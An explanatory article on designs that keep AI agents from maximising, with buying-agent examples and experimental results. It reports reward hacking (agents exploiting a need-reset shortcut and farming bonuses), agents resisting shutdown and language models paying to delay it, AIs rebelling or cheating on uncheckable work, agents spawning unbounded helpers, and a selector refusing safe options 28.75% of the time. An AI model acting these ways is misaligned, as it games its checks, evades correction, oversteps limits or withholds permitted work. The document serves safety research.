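A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designer trusts, such as how often a careful person would take each action. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

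The design limits harm that the score leaves out. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of an action *a* in the trusted distribution, *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and *h*(*a*) the hidden harm it does, which is never negative. Keeping only the best fraction *q* makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action, and therefore

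Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted actions have an expected harm of 0.001 and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01.

Suppose the buying agent's trusted distribution is its owner's last 1,000 orders. One order was a typing error that bought all 100 units in the supplier's warehouse, and the other 999 were spread evenly between 11 and 30 units. The agent scores one point per unit bought, and emptying the warehouse counts as a harm of 1.

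| *q* | Orders it picks from | Typical order | Chance of emptying the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 1,000 | 11 to 30 units | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | The largest 100 | 29 or 30 units | 1% |
| 0.01 | The largest 10 | 30 units | 10% |
| 0.001 | The largest one | 100 units | 100% |

In every row, the harm is as large as the limit allows, because the mistyped order is also the highest-scoring one. At *q* = 0.1 the agent usually buys 29 or 30 units, which is more than the owner needs but far fewer than a maximiser would buy. Its objective is still unbounded, and it buys a moderate amount only because the owner nearly always did.

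No method can give a better guarantee than a quantilizer from the same information. A comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this the important part of Taylor's work. If a method makes some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it originally was, all the hidden harm might lie in that action. Among methods that stay within this limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows.

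The proof fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose 1% of the trusted actions each do 100 units of hidden harm and another 1% each do 99.9 units of hidden good. The average harm is again 0.001. But if the harmful actions are in the top tenth and the helpful ones are not, one in ten of the quantilizer's choices is harmful, and its expected harm is 10 instead of 0.01. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee.

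Quantilizing is also weaker on long tasks. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, each step can multiply the probability of a given sequence by up to 1/*q*. With *q* = 0.1, three steps can make a sequence 1,000 times likelier, which could raise an expected harm of 0.001 to 1. If each step does its own separate harm, the total is still at most ten times the trusted total. The danger arises when steps that are harmless individually cause harm in combination, as when an agent places four ordinary orders for 30 units in a row and empties the warehouse.

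The agent could instead rank complete plans and choose from the best tenth, which keeps the original factor of ten. However, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the task. For a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that avoids searching through every plan, and shows that the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The paper assumes that the hidden harm adds up over the steps, like a penalty in the agent's reward, so its results may not apply to a disaster that needs a particular combination of steps.

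### Where the trusted actions come from

Nobody can list every safe action with its probability, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a model on human text and asking it how a good person would do the task. To quantilize with *q* = 0.1, a program can draw about ten answers from the model and return the one with the highest score. This makes any given answer at most ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw, so the same limit on harm applies.

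The model might describe someone who believes they are good but isn't. Drawing more answers also brings in less ordinary ones, perhaps including the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human. The post therefore concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than the underlying model only by becoming more dangerous. Quantilizing is also inefficient, because a thousand draws take a thousand times as much computation as one but narrow the choice only about as much as ten yes-or-no questions would.

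Developers of language models already use this method, usually under the name "best-of-*n*", and it can go wrong when *n* is large. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the best setting, but any such search needs some measure of true quality, which is the difficulty that Maier and colleagues raised. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unusual for the model, so they need a much higher original score to win.

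Ordinary language model training often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. This looks similar to quantilization, but the penalty applies to the average difference between the two versions, so it does not strictly limit how much likelier any single answer can become. Taylor's guarantee depends on that limit.

### Aiming for a range

In the SatisfIA project, led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, the user gives the agent an "aspiration", a range in which the expected total of some quantity must fall. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the aspiration can cover several quantities at once. One example is to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most €1 each. The agent tracks the apples, oranges and money separately and never adds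 them up into a single score.

In the simplest case, an agent has two actions, one that returns 0 and one that returns 10, and an aspiration of exactly 4. If it takes the second action with probability *p*, its expected return is 10*p*, so *p* must be 0.4. In general,

*p* = (aspiration − lower return) / (higher return − lower return).

The agent can meet any aspiration from 0 to 10 this way, but not one of 12.

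For a longer task, the agent first works backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each situation. After each action, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position in the range for the situation it has reached.

Suppose the buying agent aims for 20 units over two days. On the first day it orders 15 units from a supplier who delivers two times in three and otherwise sends nothing. On the second day it can buy up to 30 units from a shop. This plan can produce an average of 10 to 40 units, and 20 is a third of the way up that range. The agent therefore aims a third of the way up the second day's range and buys 10 units, whether or not the first order arrived. It finishes with 25 units two times in three and with 10 otherwise, which averages 20.

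Dima and colleagues prove that their method always meets a feasible aspiration if the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of situations, none of which the agent can visit twice. The preparatory work grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves and outcomes.

But the guarantee applies only to the average. The agent in the example could have finished with exactly 20 units by buying 5 or 20 on the second day, depending on the delivery. Armstrong noted that an agent could also satisfy an average by mixing extreme actions.

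Unlike a maximum, which often leaves only one acceptable plan, a target range usually leaves many, so the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. It first picks a candidate action by these criteria. If that action alone would miss the range, the agent sometimes takes a second action that misses in the other direction, just often enough to bring the average within the range.

One criterion is how much the total varies. An agent that prefers low variation would choose a supplier who always delivered the 15 units, because it would then need exactly 5 more. Another criterion is how far a plan departs from the way people normally do the task. A third, "disordering potential", measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given situation if it tried. A buying agent that obtained the password to its supplier's whole network would do badly on this criterion even if it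 never used the password.

Dima and colleagues warn against minimising any of these measures, because that would mean optimising a new proxy objective. They suggest adding the measures into a single danger score, *L*, and choosing a plan at random with probability proportional to exp(−*βL*), where *β* sets how strongly the agent prefers safer plans. They regard the randomness itself as a safeguard, because an acceptable action chosen at random is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. However, the agent will sometimes choose a riskier plan. If *β* is 1 and the agent must choose between plans with danger scores of 1 and 2, it chooses the riskier one about 27% of the time.

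Heitzig's *My lab’s small AI safety agenda* adds that an aspiration should include a probability of success well below 100%. Otherwise the agent could start to maximise its certainty, as in the recount argument.

Readers of the agenda raised the more basic objection that any agent with consistent preferences can be described as maximising something. Heitzig replied that this is trivially true. Anyone can invent a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, but the agent did not choose its action by trying to maximise that function. Another reader argued that competent agents with the wrong goals are the real danger, and that a world of 10% paperclips and 90% other things nobody wants is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig thought that people might survive the loss of a tenth of the world. Both could be right, because an aspiration limits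 only the quantities it is set for.

### Several targets at once

Roland Pihlakas, who ran the BioBlue experiments with Kuriakose, favours homeostatic objectives for several quantities at once. Animals need food, water and rest, and too much of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A simple way to write this is

score = −Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *T<sub>i</sub>*)²

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the level of each quantity, *T<sub>i</sub>* its target and *w<sub>i</sub>* its importance. Squaring the errors is what makes balance pay. Suppose two quantities matter equally, and the agent can only decide how to divide a total error of 20 between them.

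| Error in the first | Error in the second | Score if errors simply add up | Score if errors are squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −20 | −200 |
| 5 | 15 | −20 | −250 |
| 0 | 20 | −20 | −400 |

If an agent's score falls by the square of each error, reducing an error from 20 to 19 gains 39 points, while reducing one from 1 to 0 gains only 1. The agent therefore works on whatever is furthest from its target, and a small penalty for effort is enough to make it leave minor errors alone.

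For something like savings, where more is nearly always somewhat better, designers can use a concave score, in which each extra unit adds less than the last. If the score is the sum of the square roots of two quantities that total 100, an even split scores 14.1, a 90/10 split scores 12.6, and putting everything into one scores 10.

A concave score of this kind is still an unbounded objective. Each additional unit adds less to the score, but the agent has no reason to stop unless something else outweighs that gain. An agent scored on the square root of its stock would take all 100 units if there were no penalty for taking them. With a penalty of 0.1 points per unit, it would stop at 25, because the twenty-sixth would raise the square root by only 0.099.

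Targets don't have this problem, but they give the agent a reason to remove uncertainty. If the agent loses points equal to its squared error, its average loss is the square of its average error plus the variance. Suppose the buying agent's stock averages exactly its target of 20 units, but theft and late deliveries give it a standard deviation of 2. The agent loses 4 points on average, which it would gain back if it used guards and cameras to remove all the variation.

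A second target, for spending, can prevent this. If the guards pushed spending 3 units over that target, the agent would lose 9 points, more than it gained from the guards. This works only if the designer remembered to include spending, so a homeostatic agent can still have the problem of omitted features that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The designer must also decide whether the job is to deliver 20 units once or to keep 20 on the shelf. In the second case, every customer who takes a unit lowers the agent's score, which could give it a reason to keep customers out.

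Concave scores also make an agent less willing to gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies this to an AI that might rebel against its developers. It proposes paying AIs for their work, so that those with bad goals would have something to lose. Suppose a rebellion has a one in ten chance of winning a million units of resources and otherwise wins nothing. An AI that values every unit equally would need at least 100,000 units to make cooperation worthwhile. For an AI whose score is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of units it holds, 3 units would be enough.

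Developers would first have to produce an AI with such preferences and keep them stable. In discussion with readers, Forethought noted that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, so the AI would still be a maximiser. Another worry in that discussion was that an AI might reason its way out of risk aversion.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* instead proposes satiating an AI that partly wants reward, by giving it that reward so that it can concentrate on its work. Otherwise the AI may cheat on work that people can't check, much as a hungry dog has little reason to help its trainer if it can reach spilled food. The proposal can succeed only if a limited amount of reward is enough to satisfy the AI and takes few resources to provide.

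### Charging for effort and side effects

A designer can also keep the goal unchanged and subtract a penalty for every action, hour or dollar. The agent then stops when the next step would gain less than the penalty. This solves the recount problem, but it doesn't limit the agent if the gain from each step stays above the penalty. An agent that earns a point for every unit and loses half a point for ordering it still orders all 100.

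The choice of penalty also affects how an agent uses resources. Penalizing the time it takes makes it favor speed, so it might exhaust the nearest supplier's stock instead of waiting for deliveries from several suppliers. A fishery owner with a high discount rate behaves the same way.

A side-effect penalty lowers the agent's score for changes it makes outside its task. Suppose other customers need 80 of the supplier's 100 units, and the agent earns one point for each unit it buys but loses two for each unit those customers have to go without. The agent stops at the right number, 20, without knowing how many units its owner needs, because buying a twenty-first would gain one point and lose two.

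Penalties of this kind need a baseline, and each obvious choice has a flaw. If the agent loses points whenever the warehouse differs from its starting state, it has a reason to stop people from shopping there. Comparing the warehouse with how it would have been without the agent avoids this, but can lead the agent to undo its own good work. Suppose the agent is rewarded for mending a leaking roof, which saves goods that the rain would have ruined. The saved goods count as a side effect, so the agent could reduce its penalty by ruining them after it collects the reward.

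Someone must also list the side effects that matter. Disordering potential doesn't require such a list because it measures unpredictability in general, but it does not distinguish harmful disorder from harmless disorder. A penalty can also be too small. If each unit were worth three points instead of one, the agent above would take all 100 despite the penalty. A minimum that the agent cannot trade away would prevent this.

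### Thresholds and refusals in language models

Researchers have recently tried such minimums with language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, which guides a model's choice of each token to maximise one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping the expected value of others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. SITAlign works while the model is writing, so different users can have different thresholds without the model being retrained.

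To choose a threshold, the researchers generated 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts. A separate model scored the answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 seemed good enough. With a threshold on harmlessness, SITAlign beat a method that combined the scores into a weighted sum by 22.3% on helpfulness, also judged by GPT-4. The weighted-sum method did better on harmlessness, as one would expect, because it continued to optimize for it.

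This method satisfices on every score except the main one, helpfulness, which still has no satiation point. The paper leaves open whether the method prevents over-optimisation of a flawed score. The threshold applies to an expected value, so an individual answer can still fall below it.

Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, built a small model called bartleby-1.2 that chooses among actions proposed by an AI agent. Most of the team work for the company Evercursion. The design follows the economist Reinhard Selten's theory of how people adjust their aspirations. The model has an aspiration level for each goal, such as security or speed. If some option meets every level with room to spare, the model raises the level for the most urgent goal. If no option does, it lowers the level for a less important goal by one step, but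 never below a fixed floor. If every option falls below at least one floor, the model rejects them all.

In one example, an agent offers to fix a storage problem by either wiping a live database or cracking the system's passwords. A model that must pick one would choose the less harmful option.

Bartleby and a simpler model with an added "none of these" option both refused all 80 sets of technical and other options in which every choice was bad. The simpler model failed when the researchers changed the priorities or floors, because it had no way to take them into account. When only the floors changed, bartleby adapted correctly in 24 of 48 pairs of cases in one set of tests and in all 30 in another. It was also overcautious, refusing in 28.75% of cases designed to have a safe choice, compared with 12.5% for the simpler model. The floors are strict, but bartleby has to estimate whether an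 option falls below them, and its estimate can be wrong.

### Choosing the number

Each of these designs requires someone to choose a number, whether a fraction, a range, a target, a price or a floor. If the target is impossible to reach, the agent may never stop.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a simple learner that scores each option by subtracting an aspiration level from the option's average result, then multiplying the difference by the option's share of past tries. The learner always picks the option with the highest score. When every option's average is below the aspiration level, a rarely tried option has a score only slightly below zero, so the learner goes back to it.

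Suppose one supplier delivers on time 60% of the time and another 50%, and the learner's aspiration level is 90%. The suppliers fall short by 30 and 40 percentage points. The learner eventually divides its orders so that share times shortfall is equal for both, and it keeps sending about 57% to the better supplier and 43% to the worse one indefinitely. With an aspiration level of 55%, it would eventually settle on the better supplier.

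The best level for finding the top option lies between the best and second-best results, but the learner does not know these results in advance. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, adjusting the level based on evidence reduced the losses. But, as with Simon's adjustable aspirations, an agent that keeps raising its level starts to resemble a maximiser.

This objection is more serious when a wrong number does more harm. An owner who needs 20 units and sets a target of 25 ends up with five spare units. In the earlier example, setting *q* at 0.001 instead of 0.1 guarantees that the agent will empty the warehouse. A target is therefore safer when the owner knows roughly how much is enough, and a quantilizer is more useful when the owner can recognise normal behaviour but can't say how much is enough.

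### Satisfied agents that build unsatisfied ones

An agent with a limited goal might still create another agent whose goal has no limit. Suppose an agent loses a point for every hour it works. It could spend a minute starting a copy of itself without that penalty, and the copy could then work day and night on tiny improvements. A satisficer could also build a maximiser without breaking its own rule.

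MIRI argues that quantilizers may avoid the problem if handing control to a maximiser would be bizarre under the trusted distribution. By the earlier proof, if people build a dangerous maximiser in one case out of 1,000, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 does so in at most one out of 100. But advertisers start optimisers every day when they turn on automated bidding, so an agent that learned from their behaviour could do the same.

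For the other designs, the reply depends on whether the agent is held responsible for what its helpers do. If the score includes the effort and spending of every program the agent starts, the agent scores no better by starting a copy than by doing the work itself. A homeostatic agent would also lose points if its helper overshot a target, provided the agent could foresee the overshoot. An aspiration-based agent could reject a powerful helper because of its disordering potential, although the proof by Dima and colleagues guarantees only the expected total. These replies work best where something outside the agent can trace the helpers, for instance when they all draw on one account with a spending limit.

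### Competition with maximisers

Even if a limited agent behaves perfectly, people may prefer one that pursues its goal further. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* expresses doubt that quantilizers could compete with larger models trained for longer, because drawing so many answers takes so much compute. Heitzig counters in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that an agent can avoid maximising without being weak. Maximising a flawed proxy tends to give poor results by the standard people care about, so a non-maximising agent could serve its owner better.

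Heitzig is probably right when the owner bears the cost of excess. In the earlier advertising example, a bidder that stopped at three conversions earned its advertiser more profit than one that bought all four. Advertisers who noticed this would choose the bidder that stopped, though the platform earns more from the one that bought all four.

The objection is much stronger when agents share a resource, because whatever one leaves, another can take. Chile's krill boats left the Antarctic Peninsula early, but the catch there still reached a record. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, selfish agents prevailed in large groups. Heitzig's agenda includes studying mixed populations of optimisers and non-optimisers, and looking for ways the non-optimisers could cooperate to punish maximisers, but it reports no results.

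Until someone finds such a strategy, limited agents that share a resource still need a hard cap that applies to everyone. Suppose five customers each need 20 of the supplier's 100 units, and four of them use agents that stop at 20. If the fifth customer's agent has an unbounded objective and orders first, the other four get nothing. A hard cap of 20 units per customer would leave enough for all of them.

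## Tests of bounded rewards in trained agents

A limited objective helps only if training produces an agent that pursues it competently. Researchers have begun to test whether it does, mostly in small simulated grid worlds. The agents have often failed, even when the reward did not encourage failure.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a detailed test with agents trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, an algorithm learns over many attempts, or episodes, to favour actions that earn more reward.

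### A reward with a ceiling

In the main task, DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Reaching the goal earns up to one point, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. Metoyer added a second reward for relieving three needs: to see new parts of the maze, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step, up to 1. For example, picking up the key returns the second need to zero.

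The total need, *D*, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. The reward at each step is the fall in *D*, which is negative if *D* rises. Over an episode of *T* steps, these rewards add up to

(*D<sub>0</sub>* − *D<sub>1</sub>*) + (*D<sub>1</sub>* − *D<sub>2</sub>*) + … + (*D<sub>T−1</sub>* − *D<sub>T</sub>*) = *D<sub>0</sub>* − *D<sub>T</sub>*

because everything between the first and last terms cancels. *D<sub>T</sub>* cannot be negative, so the agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs. It can drop the key and pick it up again, but this only wins back what it lost while the need was growing.

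### Agents that could reset their own needs

The agents had one action that normally did nothing. For some agents, Metoyer changed this action to set all three needs to zero. An agent that used it on the first step collected the full 0.75 at once.

The runs varied in how fast the needs grew and in whether the algorithm rescaled each batch of feedback to a standard size before learning from it. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

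| Task | Growth of each need per step | Feedback rescaled | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In total, agents with the reset solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. KeyCorridor is a similar task in which the agent unlocks a door to reach a ball.

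When the reset was used, agents that received the second reward did worse than agents that received only the first. With rescaling, agents that received only the reward for reaching the goal solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the reward for relieving slow-growing needs raised this to all 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

### The best plan still solved the maze

The agents cheated and gave up on the maze, even though they could have earned more by also solving it. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, however it behaves. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each maze and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by using the reset once or twice and also solving the maze. The agents trained on DoorKey with the reset earned only about 0.7.

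The fault was therefore in the learning, not in what the reward favoured. By contrast, the agent that circled in CoastRunners scored more by not finishing the race.

The agents also did not learn to press the reset over and over. When their needs grew slowly, they used it less often than they would have by choosing among their seven actions at random. Their behaviour overall was close to random. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%.

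Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random uses the reset about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75. The only large reward left is for reaching the goal, which a random agent rarely does, and frequent small rewards from the reset may mask its effect on learning. The records are consistent with this. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, usually early in training. But only 7 of the 77 agents that reached it and still ended up failing had partly learned the task before getting worse.

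### Charging for each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a charge from the agent's reward each time it used the reset, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and rescaling.

| Charge per reset | Runs solved | Resets per 100 steps | Typical length of an episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1 | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0 | 22 steps |

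A penalty of 0.1 was enough to deter resets, even though the first reset gives a reward of 0.75, because an agent that solves the maze relieves most of its needs on the way. Metoyer calculated that in a simplified maze the reset improved the best plan by only about 0.012, so even a penalty of 0.02 would outweigh the benefit. The same reasoning applied to the penalty on recounting stock.

At a charge of 0.1, agents in 7 of the 20 runs still used the reset at least once per episode on average, and learning was slower than at a charge of 1. A designer also has to know that a shortcut exists before setting a charge for it. Metoyer knew about this one because it was built into the experiment.

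### Comparison with an unbounded bonus

Some agents instead received a fixed bonus every time they picked something up or changed the state of a door, with no limit on repeats. In all 20 runs, the agents repeated these actions just to collect the bonus. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned about 77 points from the bonus, compared with at most one point for reaching the goal.

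These runs did not use rescaling. Under the same condition, no agent farmed the bounded reward, so the ceiling did protect against this failure. With rescaling, some agents also farmed the bounded reward. None of 20 did so when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The agents gained nothing by farming, and those that farmed at the fastest growth rate, 1/20, lost more than a point per episode because they kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum.

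### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. One failed hypothesis was a formula for predicting how often agents would farm. Another was that agents farm because they get into the habit before they first find the goal. If so, starting agents close to the goal early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 normally.

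Metoyer also expected farming in KeyCorridor, but no agent was still doing it by the end of training. The prediction that a charge of 0.1 would leave most agents failing was wrong too. This second mistake is encouraging because the remedy worked better than Metoyer had predicted.

The study covers two small grid worlds and one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer considers the reward for varying actions the most important setting left untested, because the failed agents behaved almost at random. Because of a software fault, agents also got no reward for opening doors in their first few episodes, and the effect on the results is unknown. The reset was always available, which may not be true of shortcuts in real systems.

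### Eating enough in a grid world

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested agents in a world of 25 squares containing food and, in some tasks, water. In the simplest task, more food was always better. In two others, the agent lost points for having too little or too much. In another, food grew back more slowly when little was left. The nine kinds of trained agent combined three learning algorithms with three neural network designs. Each trained for about a million steps and was then tested on new layouts.

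| Task | Acting at random | Best trained agent | Worst trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much food as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 0.50 | 19.90 |
| The right amount of food | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.35 | 8.20 |
| The right amounts of food and water | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.61 | 16.12 |
| Food that can run out | 9.04 | 4.67 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The best agents were almost perfect when more was better, but no trained agent did noticeably better than chance at keeping to the right amount. The hand-written rules show the task was possible. Training and testing on the same layout raised the best score for the right amount of food slightly, to −72.91.

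The scores combine the penalties for too much and too little, so the agents may have starved, and these results don't prove that training turns agents into maximisers. Longer training might have improved the scores. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, a 2022 paper, suggests that dividing an agent into modules might also help when it has several needs to balance.

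When food could run out, the random agent did best because it was slow to find any, which gave the food time to spread across the map. Pihlakas had not given the hand-written agent any rule for conserving food.

The language model GPT-4o mini also took each test, but only once. It scored 19.95 when more food was better and −92.75 when it needed the right amount. When it had to share one square of food with another agent, it scored 11.35, while the trained agents all scored below −80. In the BioBlue experiments, the same model usually kept a single level near its target, but there it could choose an amount directly instead of walking to the food.

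### Quantilizers and aspirations in practice

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a misleading proxy objective. In the first, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned. An optimiser trained on this score leaned forward and fell over. In the second, a car that scored points for being far to the right stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish. In the third, a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever.

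The quantilizers, which learned by imitating only the human attempts that scored highest on the proxy, beat the optimiser on the true objective in all three tasks. However, an agent that imitated all the human attempts did slightly better than the quantilizers at driving and pinball. Quantilizing clearly helped only in the hopping robot task, when the agent imitated the top 1% of attempts.

Pinball should have been the quantilizers' best task, because it was the only one where their mathematical guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the agent can copy the chosen attempts exactly, but Carey's agents learned an approximation from 380 recorded games. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* argues that quantilizing may help most when situations with a truly high reward greatly outnumber those with a falsely high one.

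Aspiration-based agents have had less testing. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes a two-month project, supervised by Heitzig, that adapted two standard learning algorithms to aim for a given expected total reward. The method was promising in simple problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few options, but it fell short in more complex ones.

Some researchers doubt that such designs are worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that satisficers and quantilizers will lose a lot of performance because they limit an agent's planning in every situation, including safe ones. The pinball and driving results give this view some support, since plain imitation performed as well or better.

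### Training agents not to mind when they stop

Other researchers have tried to make agents indifferent to how long they run, so that the agents do not resist being shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its off-switch unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. More patient agents will sacrifice more to do either.

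The proposed remedy is to train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent should do as well as it can whether a run is short or long, but not favour either length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this with simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), and Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026).

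Their grid-world agents collect coins until time runs out, and can press a button to get more time. Each agent plays the same maze 32 times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

*λ*<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

where *k* is the number of possible run lengths, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant *λ* is 0.9.

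Suppose there are two run lengths and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, *a* is 2 for the long run and 0 for the short one, so coins are worth 0.9 times their normal value in a long run and about 1.11 times in a short one. Alternating would earn more, but the agent cannot remember what it did last time, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by *m* makes a perfect short run worth as much as a perfect long one.

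Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same run length, to 1, for choosing each of two lengths equally often. Their agents scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with a second algorithm, while ordinary agents scored close to 0. Being indifferent to length did not make the agents less capable in these tests. They collected about three-quarters of the coins available in a run of the length they had chosen. In the new mazes, this was 11% more than ordinary agents collected with PPO and 18% more with the second algorithm. Acting partly at random may have kept them from memorising the training mazes.

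A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models. After training the models, the researchers gave them a new kind of choice, in which they could give up points to make a long run more likely. Suppose a long run earns 10 points, a short run earns 4, and the two are equally likely. Giving up one point raises the chance of a long run to 90%. The expected score rises from 7 to 8.4, so a maximiser would give up the point. An agent indifferent to run length would not, because it would end up with one point less whichever run it got.

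| Model | Chance of choosing the longer run, before training | After training | Chance of paying to delay shutdown, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 48.7% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 50.2% | 42% | 23% |

The models had not trained on such choices, so the reduction is a good sign, but a 23% or 30% chance of paying would be far too high for an agent that could do real damage. Llama also generalized too broadly from its training. It tended to avoid affecting its running time even when doing so would have raised its score in both short and long runs. In reply to a reader, one of the researchers acknowledged that an agent trained this way could still create other agents, though exact copies would also be indifferent.

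Making an agent indifferent to how long it runs does not limit what it takes while it is running. The agents in the mazes still tried to collect every coin they could reach. A buying agent trained this way might let its owner switch it off at any moment, but still buy all 100 units if nobody switched it off.

### What a good test would need

None of these studies was designed to test whether an agent stops when it has enough but could easily take more. Their results suggest several requirements for such a test, but these are inferences, and nobody has yet tried them together.

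A test should keep running after the agent has met its goal. Metoyer's episodes ended when the agent solved the maze, so they could not show what it would have done next. The agent should also be able to get more than it needs easily. If a buying agent's goal is 20 units and the supplier has only 20 to sell, ending up with 20 does not show restraint.

The agent also needs an action that does nothing. In Metoyer's mazes, the reset replaced that action. In one setting, agents chose the action in 9.6% of steps when it reset their needs and in 8.1% when it did nothing, so an agent that used the reset was not necessarily trying to cheat.

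Researchers should compare the results with those of an agent that acts at random. In Pihlakas's world, a random agent looked the best at conservation only because it was slow to find food. In Metoyer's study, some agents that had never learned the maze picked up the key often enough to count as farming. Tests also need many trials. Pihlakas saw agents do well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%. At that rate, a test of ten trials has about a 60% chance of missing the failure.

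The last requirement is to repeat the test in simulation without a hard cap, because an agent stopped by a cap can look the same as one that stopped because it had enough. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 Mini agents shared a resource with an average efficiency of 0.96 under a hidden cap and 0.83 without one. The capped runs alone would have made the agents seem much better at sharing than they were.
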